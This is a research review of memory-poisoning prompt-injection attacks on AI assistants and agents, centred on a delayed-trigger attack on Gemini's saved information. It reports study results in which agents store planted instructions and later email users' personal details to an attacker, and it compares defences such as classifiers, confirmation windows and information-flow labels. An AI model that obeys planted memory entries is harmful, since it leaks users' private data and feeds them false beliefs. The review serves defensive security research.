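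In 40 runs each, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the attacker's address but never sent anything to it. They sent almost no emails, because the user had asked only for a draft. Leong then changed the last request to supply the content and ask the agent to send the email. GPT-5.4 copied in the attacker in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 and Haiku 4.5 in 6. A planted entry that does nothing after one request may still take effect after another, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a model resists it unless the trigger gave the model a chance to act.

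The wording of the entry also mattered. In the follow-up runs with GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, the agent sent the email in 11 of the 17 runs where it had stored a plain order to forward messages. It never sent the email in the other 23 runs, where it had stored a warning, a note to verify the rule, or nothing that named the address.

Leong's figures replace much lower ones from an earlier version of the paper, in which a programming error discarded the attacker's rule when the agent saved it. When Leong put the error back, successful attacks on GPT-5.1 fell from ten in ten runs to none.

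Pulipaka and colleagues studied the same stage by planting memories directly in the store and starting new conversations. Once a memory was in the context, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers reflected it in 83 percent of conversations on a related topic and 5 percent of those on unrelated topics. For agents carrying out tasks, the figures were 89 and 17 percent. A false memory is thus most likely to influence users when they ask about a related topic, which supports Rehberger's concern about later decisions. The lower rates on unrelated topics also support Google's view that the effect on a typical session is limited.

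The overall success rate depends on three steps:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

For false preferences and personal details in Gemini 3.1 Pro, when the later question is on a related topic, this gives about $0.89 \times 0.90 \times 0.83 \approx 0.66$. If Google's app adds every saved entry to each new chat, as it appears to, the middle factor is 1. The same-turn rule was meant to keep the first factor near zero for instructions in an outsider's document. Rehberger's delay raised it again, but the size of the increase is unknown because none of the four studies tested a memory write triggered by a user's reply.

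### How long a planted memory lasts

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, built an email assistant and sent it a malicious message. When the user had the assistant read the inbox, the assistant stored an instruction to wait until the user discussed money, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents, and then email the attacker what the user had said. Up to 100 ordinary conversations passed before the user raised one of these topics. An attack counted as successful only if the attacker received all the personal details in the user's message.

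The researchers tuned each malicious email to the topic, the type of memory and any defence. For up to 40 rounds, a program produced eight variants, tested them on the assistant and kept the better ones. The researchers then tested the best email on new cases, running 60 trials for each reported figure.

One of the four memory designs tested was a list of entries that the assistant adds to the context of every conversation, which resembles Gemini's saved information. After 100 conversations with this design and no defence, the attack succeeded 85 percent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 percent of the time against GPT-5-mini. With the other three designs, the rates were 80 to 100 percent for Gemini and 60 to 85 percent for GPT-5-mini.

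The rates varied a good deal with the order of the conversations but did not decline steadily as more of them passed, so time alone is unlikely to remove the danger of a planted memory. Li and colleagues found that once Qwen3.5-Plus had saved a planted instruction to memory, it acted on it 41 percent of the time at the first trigger. Where that failed, a second trigger in a new conversation raised the total to 86 percent.

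All four studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro (Leong's used a preview version), and the success rates for planted instructions range from 9 to 100 percent. Much of this variation probably comes from how much each study's design helped the attacker. Li and colleagues used fixed templates without adapting them to each model. In Leong's study, the user asked the agent to save rules, and the fake policy looked like one. Das and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the assistant's instructions and tools, and kept improving the email until it worked. An attacker facing Google's app would know less and have to get past defences that none of these agents had.

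### How well defences worked

The simplest defence is an extra instruction in the system prompt. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models not to save memories based on outside content, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from saving 89 percent of the false preferences and personal details to saving none. The same instruction barely affected GPT-5.4, which still saved 97 percent. An automatically refined version stopped GPT-5.4 from saving any and reduced Kimi K2.6's rate to 6 percent. But when the researchers adapted the attack to this defence, Kimi's rate went back up to 65 percent.

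An instruction of this kind can also come later, when the agent has already saved the planted rule and is about to act on it. Leong tested this and five other defences on nine open-weight models in 5,040 runs, half of which were attacks. The agent saved something in every attack run. Leong had chosen the models because they were vulnerable, so the test was whether a defence could stop the agent from acting on what it had saved. The instruction, placed in the system prompt, told the agent to check where remembered facts came from and to refuse those that ordered it to send data out. It made no difference in any model whose vulnerability Leong could reproduce.

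In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 obeyed a ban on acting on remembered email rules in all 50 runs, and GPT-4.1-mini ignored it in all 50.

Whether a filter catches malicious instructions depends on which text it checks and how capable it is. Two of Leong's filters checked only the user's message, so they missed the planted policy, which came from a document. Two others checked the documents but failed to recognize the policy as an attack. One of these was a small language model, and a somewhat larger one also missed the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged it 50 times out of 50, with no false alarms in 50 presentations of harmless documents. That is encouraging for content classifiers, which Google's November 2025 fix relies on. But Leong used the same malicious document every time, so the test is weak evidence of how well the models would detect varied attacks.

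Li and colleagues tried a monitor that also checks each proposed change to memory or skills and blocks those it considers unsafe. It cut the average success rate across four models from 32 to 16 percent.

Das and colleagues tested rules that do not require anything to recognize an attack. Their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the list-type memory were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
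|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 74% |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 85% | 59% |
| Block memory writes for the rest of the conversation once the assistant has read the inbox | 0% | 54% |
| Block sending email in any conversation that has involved the inbox or an entry derived from it | 0% | 51% |

The rule that blocks memory writes is close to what Nassi and colleagues had recommended to Google. It would also block a write triggered by a "yes" typed later in the same conversation, though Das and colleagues did not test such a trigger. A considerable drawback is that the assistant can no longer save anything useful it finds in an email. The figures for ordinary tasks are averages over seven types of task, and under each of the last two rules the assistant failed completely at one or more of them.

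Leong's most effective defence, removing the tool for recalling memories, reduced the attack success rate to zero in all seven models whose results held up on repetition. But in a further test with hosted models, three got around it by searching the company's documents again and finding the original policy. Mistral Large 3 did so in 39 of 40 runs, and GPT-5.1 in about three quarters. When Leong removed the document search as well, no attack succeeded in 905 runs. Leong did not measure how removing either tool affected work that depends on it.

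## Which guards a delayed trigger defeats

In the Einstein attack, Gemini takes in the document, writes the summary, receives the user's "yes", requests the save and, in later chats, uses the stored entry. A guard can act at any of these stages, but the delay affects only some of them.

The table lists six guards in roughly the order in which they act. Rehberger's demonstration is evidence about the same-turn rule. Nobody has published a test of the Einstein document against the other five, so those outcomes are inferred from how each guard works.

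| Guard | When it acts | What happens with the Einstein document | Does the delay help the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content classifier | When Gemini takes in the document | It may catch the instruction, because the whole instruction is in the file | No |
| Same-turn rule | In the turn in which the document arrives | It blocks nothing, because Gemini requests the save one turn later | Yes, the delay defeats the rule |
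| Context-wide rule | In every turn while the document is in the context | It blocks the save | No |
| Check that the user asked for the action | When Gemini requests the save | The result depends on whether a bare "yes" counts as asking | Yes, because the save now follows a reply from the user |
| Confirmation that shows the exact memory text | After Gemini requests the save and before anything is stored | The user sees the false age and can refuse | No, if the user answers outside the chat |
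| Review of saved information | After the save | The user can find the entries and delete them | No |

### Why the same-turn rule fails

Better detection of dangerous calls would not fix the same-turn rule, because Gemini makes no forbidden call in the turn when the document arrives.

One measure that Nassi and colleagues proposed, having the user confirm every tool call after the first in a single run, has the same gap. It could stop an email from making the assistant search the mailbox and forward the results in the same run. In the Einstein attack, the save is the only call in its turn, so the measure would not apply.

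However, the attack still needs the instruction to enter the context as text and Gemini to request a memory write, and a guard can examine both steps despite the delay between them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent stores a malicious entry and acts on it days or weeks later, and concludes that detection limited to a single turn cannot observe both ends of such an attack. It can still observe either end, and stopping one is enough to stop the attack.

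### Scanning the document

A classifier that scans the Einstein document receives the complete instruction, including the trigger words and the false facts. The instruction might be easier to detect because an order to save personal details is out of place in an article about a physicist. Gemini then repeats most of the instruction in its summary, so a classifier that also scanned Gemini's answers could detect it there.

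How much protection this gives depends on how well the classifier copes with unfamiliar wording. Leong found that large models recognized one fixed malicious document every time. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each injection up to six times, with no information about the defence except whether earlier attempts had succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, had stopped all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 percent succeeded after rewriting. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from zero to only 4.6 percent, which suggests that the model itself resisted many of the injections that PIGuard missed.

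With PIGuard or a similar classifier from ProtectAI, the agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the classifiers removed harmless text that the agents needed. None of these attacks waited for a later message, so the study does not show whether a delayed instruction is easier or harder to disguise.

### A rule that lasts as long as the document

A context-wide rule differs from the same-turn rule in that it also counts untrusted content from earlier turns. With the symbols used for the same-turn rule, and assuming that nothing has dropped out of the context, it is

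$$\text{blocked}(c, t) \iff S(c) \land \exists\, s \le t : U(s)$$

The guard blocks call $c$ in turn $t$ if the call uses a sensitive tool and untrusted content arrived in that turn or any earlier one. The Einstein document arrives in the first turn, so $U(1)$ is true and the guard blocks the save in the second turn. It would still block the save if the user typed the trigger word twenty turns later.

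If the assistant drops old text to make room in a long chat, the document may disappear from the context while Gemini's summary remains, with the conditional sentence still in it. The rule then has to treat the summary as untrusted content too, even though Gemini wrote it.

On Embrace The Red, Rehberger recommends such a rule, requiring the user's confirmation for every sensitive tool call once a chat contains untrusted data. Nassi and colleagues propose a stricter but narrower policy, under which the assistant should not update saved information after using a tool that brings in outside data. They do not state when the restriction should end, and their wording would need a small extension to cover the Einstein document, because the user uploaded it and no tool fetched it.

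For memory attacks, their estimate that the likelihood would fall to "unlikely" assumes two other measures as well: the limit on successive tool calls, and the comparison of what the assistant does with and without the outside data. They scored the same six factors as before, from 0 to 3:

| Factor | Before | After | Reason for the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | 1 | The attacker needs a cluster of powerful processors |
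| Expertise | 2 | 1 | The attacker needs doctoral-level skills in AI |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 3 | The attack is still possible at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | 0 | The attacker has to know how the guards work in detail |
| Preparation time | 3 | 0 | Preparation takes several months |
| User interaction | 2 | 2 | The user still only does something common |

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2}{6} = \frac{7}{6} \approx 1.17$$

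This is just inside the "unlikely" band, which runs from 0.6 up to 1.2. One more point on any factor would give 1.33, which is "moderately likely".

The result is a judgement rather than a measurement. Nassi and colleagues gave identical scores to all five classes of attack, although they propose five measures against each of two classes and only one against the misuse of a single agent's tools. The reasons also fit some guards better than others. An attacker with a processor cluster might find wording that fools a classifier, but wording can't change a fixed rule against memory writes, so the attacker would have to find a case that the rule doesn't cover, such as an upload that the software fails to count as outside data. That might take an afternoon or be impossible, and the six factors give little indication of which.

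In the second turn of the Einstein attack, comparing the chat with and without outside data would work only if the simulated version left out both the document and Gemini's summary. If it left out only the document, the summary would still contain the conditional sentence, and Gemini might request the save in both versions. The comparison would then find no difference.

### What the user loses

If a user shares a dietitian's letter listing foods to avoid and asks Gemini to remember the list, Gemini must refuse under a strict context-wide ban, even though the request is clear and the letter is harmless. The ban also blocks requests unrelated to the document, so someone who uploads a train timetable could not have Gemini save in the same chat that they are vegetarian.

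Both users could type the entry on the settings page, which takes little effort if it is short. They could also start a new chat, but Gemini can now draw on past chats, so the ban would have to apply again if Gemini retrieved text from the old one.

The closest measurement comes from Das and colleagues, who blocked memory writes once their email assistant had read the inbox. The average success rate on ordinary tasks fell by 20 percentage points. The assistant failed at the two of seven task types that required it to recall something saved after it had read the inbox, and did about as well as before on the other five. Das and colleagues point out that the average weights all seven types equally, which may not match how people use a particular assistant.

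The loss would probably be smaller for Gemini's saved information, since people usually know the facts about themselves that they want Gemini to keep and can type them. Rehberger's version would reduce the loss further because it asks for confirmation instead of refusing, as a ban would. The user with the dietitian's letter could then save the list with one extra step, but the protection would depend on whether users read what they confirm.

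### Who collects the "yes"

A guard that checks whether the user asked for an action depends on what counts as asking. Google had added such a check by the summer of 2025, and Yair got past it by having the user answer a harmless question. Independently of the same-turn rule, the delay helps the attacker here by placing a real message from the user immediately before the save.

A strict check could require the user's own words to name the action, so "Remember that I'm vegetarian" would pass but a bare "yes" would not. This would stop the Einstein attack, but it would also block an honest exchange in which Gemini asks whether to remember something and the user agrees. A looser check that considers Gemini's last message would allow that exchange, but in the Einstein attack that message contains the planted sentence, so the attack could pass too.

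Whether asking for confirmation stops a delayed trigger depends on where the user answers. The Einstein attack already has Gemini ask a question in the chat and treat the reply as permission. If Gemini also asked for confirmation in the chat, the planted text would be in the context while the model worded the question and interpreted the answer, so it could influence both.

A confirmation outside the chat prevents a typed reply from acting as the trigger. Ordinary software displays the text of the requested memory in a separate window and stores it only if the user clicks a button. The model cannot change the window or press the button, and typing "yes" has no effect. In Rehberger's document "no" was also a trigger word, but a button marked "no" can only cancel.

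The window needs to show the exact text of the memory entry. A user who has just agreed to learn more about Einstein might accept a request to "update your memory" without much thought, but would probably stop at a window stating that they are 102 years old and believe the earth is flat. If the model described the entry in its own words, the planted text could influence the description.

Rehberger recommends that Gemini get the user's explicit confirmation before storing any new memory, whether or not the chat contains untrusted content. He does not specify where the user should confirm. His separate rule for chats with untrusted data also covers other sensitive tools, such as those that search the user's files.

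Confirmation has its own weaknesses. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn of social engineering and of confirmation fatigue, where people approve requests without reading them because there are too many. A believable entry, such as a preference for a certain brand, could also get past a careful reader more easily than a false age. A separate window doesn't help someone talking to Gemini while driving, as in the situation Yair studied, and a spoken confirmation would again be a "yes" in the same conversation. The software could hold the entry until the user next looked at a screen, but this would cause a delay for people who really wanted something saved.

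Reviewing saved information is the last guard, and a delay in the chat does not affect it. Rehberger advises users to check the list regularly, watch for the notice that appears when Gemini saves something, and be careful with documents from untrusted sources. A false entry is usually easy to recognize, but it can affect Gemini's responses until the user finds it. Nassi and colleagues also want assistants to report completed actions and let users reverse them, but they left these measures out of their likelihood estimate because these do not prevent an attack.

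### Labels that follow the data

The context-wide rule is a simple case of information-flow control, an older computer security method. Software labels each piece of data, updates the labels as data is combined, and checks them against a policy before an action. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft use one label for whether data is trusted and another for who may read it.

Let $T$ stand for trusted and $U$ for untrusted, and let $\sqcup$ be the operation that combines two labels. Combining trusted with trusted data gives $T$, and any combination that includes untrusted data gives $U$. In the Einstein chat, the user's request is trusted and the document is not, so the first turn ends with

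$$\ell_1 = T \sqcup U = U$$

Gemini's summary inherits this label, because the model wrote it after processing the document. In the second turn, the user's "yes" is trusted, but it joins a conversation that already has the label $U$:

$$\ell_2 = \ell_1 \sqcup T = U$$

The requested save also gets the label $U$, so a policy that allows memory writes only from a trusted context blocks it. Repeating the instruction in the summary doesn't help the attacker, because the label depends on what the model had processed, not on who appears to be speaking.

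This assumes that the software labels the uploaded file separately. Costa and colleagues normally treat user messages as trusted, so a file counted as part of the user's message would be wrongly labeled trusted. Their tests end when the agent answers, so none includes a trigger in a later message. The protection in the second turn follows from their rules for combining labels, provided the product keeps the label for as long as it keeps the conversation.

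They measured the loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces and 36 attacks. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that an agent running GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The setup in the middle column is close to a context-wide rule for all tools with serious consequences, not only memory.

| Environment | No rule | Labels on the whole conversation | FIDES |
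|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without a policy, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent, but none succeeded with labels and a policy once Costa and colleagues had excluded cases they judged the benchmark had miscounted.

The travel results did not drop under the plain rule because the policy allowed most travel tools to run in an untrusted context as long as no private data leaked. The banking results fell sharply because many of those tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy forbids. How much a context-wide rule lowers results therefore depends on which tools it covers. A rule for the memory tool alone would affect almost none of these tasks.

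FIDES, the system in the last column, recovers some of the lost tasks by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. It stores the text under a name, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the task requires reading the text, FIDES gives it to a second model that has no tools. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the plain rule on average, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI. Both models are now old, so these figures probably overstate how many tasks the same design would lose today.

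Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two jobs more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. Another processes the documents and has no tools. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and a policy uses those records to allow or deny each tool call. If a user asked for a summary of the Einstein document, the program would read the file, summarize it and show the result, and nothing in the document could add a memory write to the program.

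The user's "yes" is harder to handle because the planning model needs the question at the end of the summary to know what the "yes" answers. If the software shows the planning model the summary as an ordinary part of the conversation, the planted sentence reaches the one model that should never process untrusted text.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the same kind of failure between agents. Three agents, each with a CaMeL design, were asked to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants' details on Slack. The database they used contained a malicious instruction. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarized it, both without changing their plans. But the second agent put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's planning model read the planted instruction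 and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

They had switched off CaMeL's policies on individual tool calls, one of which might have blocked the email. Their fix sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the next planning model receives only the instructions. On their benchmark, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate CaMeL agents, and none with the fix. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap that the demonstration exposed.

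In a chat, the remedy would treat Gemini's own summary as untrusted data in the next turn. The planning model would then have no access to what "yes" referred to, so the assistant might have to ask the user what they wanted. That would be a nuisance in a conversation full of short replies, but it would also stop the Einstein attack.

Other tests of CaMeL and similar designs also show a trade-off between security and performance. Among the ten defences that Ma and colleagues compared, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of the five models. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a version for agents that operate a computer's screen and mouse kept at most 57 percent of the performance of the larger commercial models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which applies information-flow control to AgentDojo's banking tasks, reports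 that some kinds of task require weaker protection and that CaMeL's defences have gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the performance losses shrank as models became more capable and were modest for the strongest ones.

Gavish's description of Google's Workspace defences includes fixed rules on confirmation and chained tool calls, but it does not mention CaMeL.

ROPE, another design in the comparison, might suit saved information better. It allows a sensitive value in a tool call only if the value can be traced to the user. For a memory write, this would let through a fact the user had typed and block an age that appeared only in the document, even if the document was still in the context. ROPE reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed by at most 7 percentage points. However, some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed ROPE, and nobody has reported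 testing it on a memory tool. The user with the dietitian's letter would still need to confirm the list, since those words came from someone else.

### When no tool call forms the memory

These guards work only when there is a memory write to examine. Google has not published how Gemini's newer Memory feature selects what to keep from stored chats. If a background process does this, an attacker may not need a trigger word, because a false statement in a document or in Gemini's summary becomes part of the stored chat, and the process could pick it up the next time it runs. Pulipaka and colleagues built such a process, and it saved more than half of the planted facts from the assistant's answers without ever receiving the malicious document.

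Some agents also write memories about their own work. *AdMem* (2026) describes a design in which a model assesses how each of the agent's actions turned out and writes a lesson for later tasks. The lesson draws on whatever text the agent encountered, so an attacker who can change that text may be able to influence the lesson without getting the agent to trust a document. The design limits the damage somewhat, because the agent can retrieve a lesson only in tasks with the same set of tools and the assessing model has instructions to replace identifying details with placeholders.

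Only the material that goes into the process is left to guard. Das and colleagues tested this on two memory designs that need no tool call. In one, a separate model extracts facts from each exchange. In the other, the software stores pieces of the conversation and retrieves those relevant to a new message. The figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the trigger coming 100 conversations after the malicious email.

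| What the software may store | Extracted facts: attacks / ordinary tasks | Pieces of conversation: attacks / ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% |
| Only the user's own messages | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% |
| Nothing after the assistant has read the inbox | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% |

Storing only the user's messages would work well in the Einstein case, because the process would receive only a request for a summary and a "yes", neither of which mentions an age of 102. But the assistant would forget its own contributions. In the design that stores pieces of conversation, the success rate on tasks that required the assistant to recall its earlier suggestions fell from 95 to 25 percent.

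Labels can also stay attached to a memory after the conversation in which it formed. Das and colleagues used such labels in a rule that blocked outgoing email, and the rule stopped every attack on all four of their memory designs. It prevents data theft but not false beliefs, because the assistant can still use a labelled entry in its answers. Costa and colleagues likewise do not normally count an answer to the user as an action that needs a check. Defending against the false facts in Rehberger's demonstration would require keeping them out of memory or having the assistant ignore them.

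Users can still review what Gemini has stored, and the newer Memory summary makes this easier where it is available. But suspicious entries are harder to spot in Memory than in saved information. Users can recognize a suspicious saved entry because they never asked Gemini to save it. They didn't ask for any of the Memory entries, so they have to judge each one by whether it is true.
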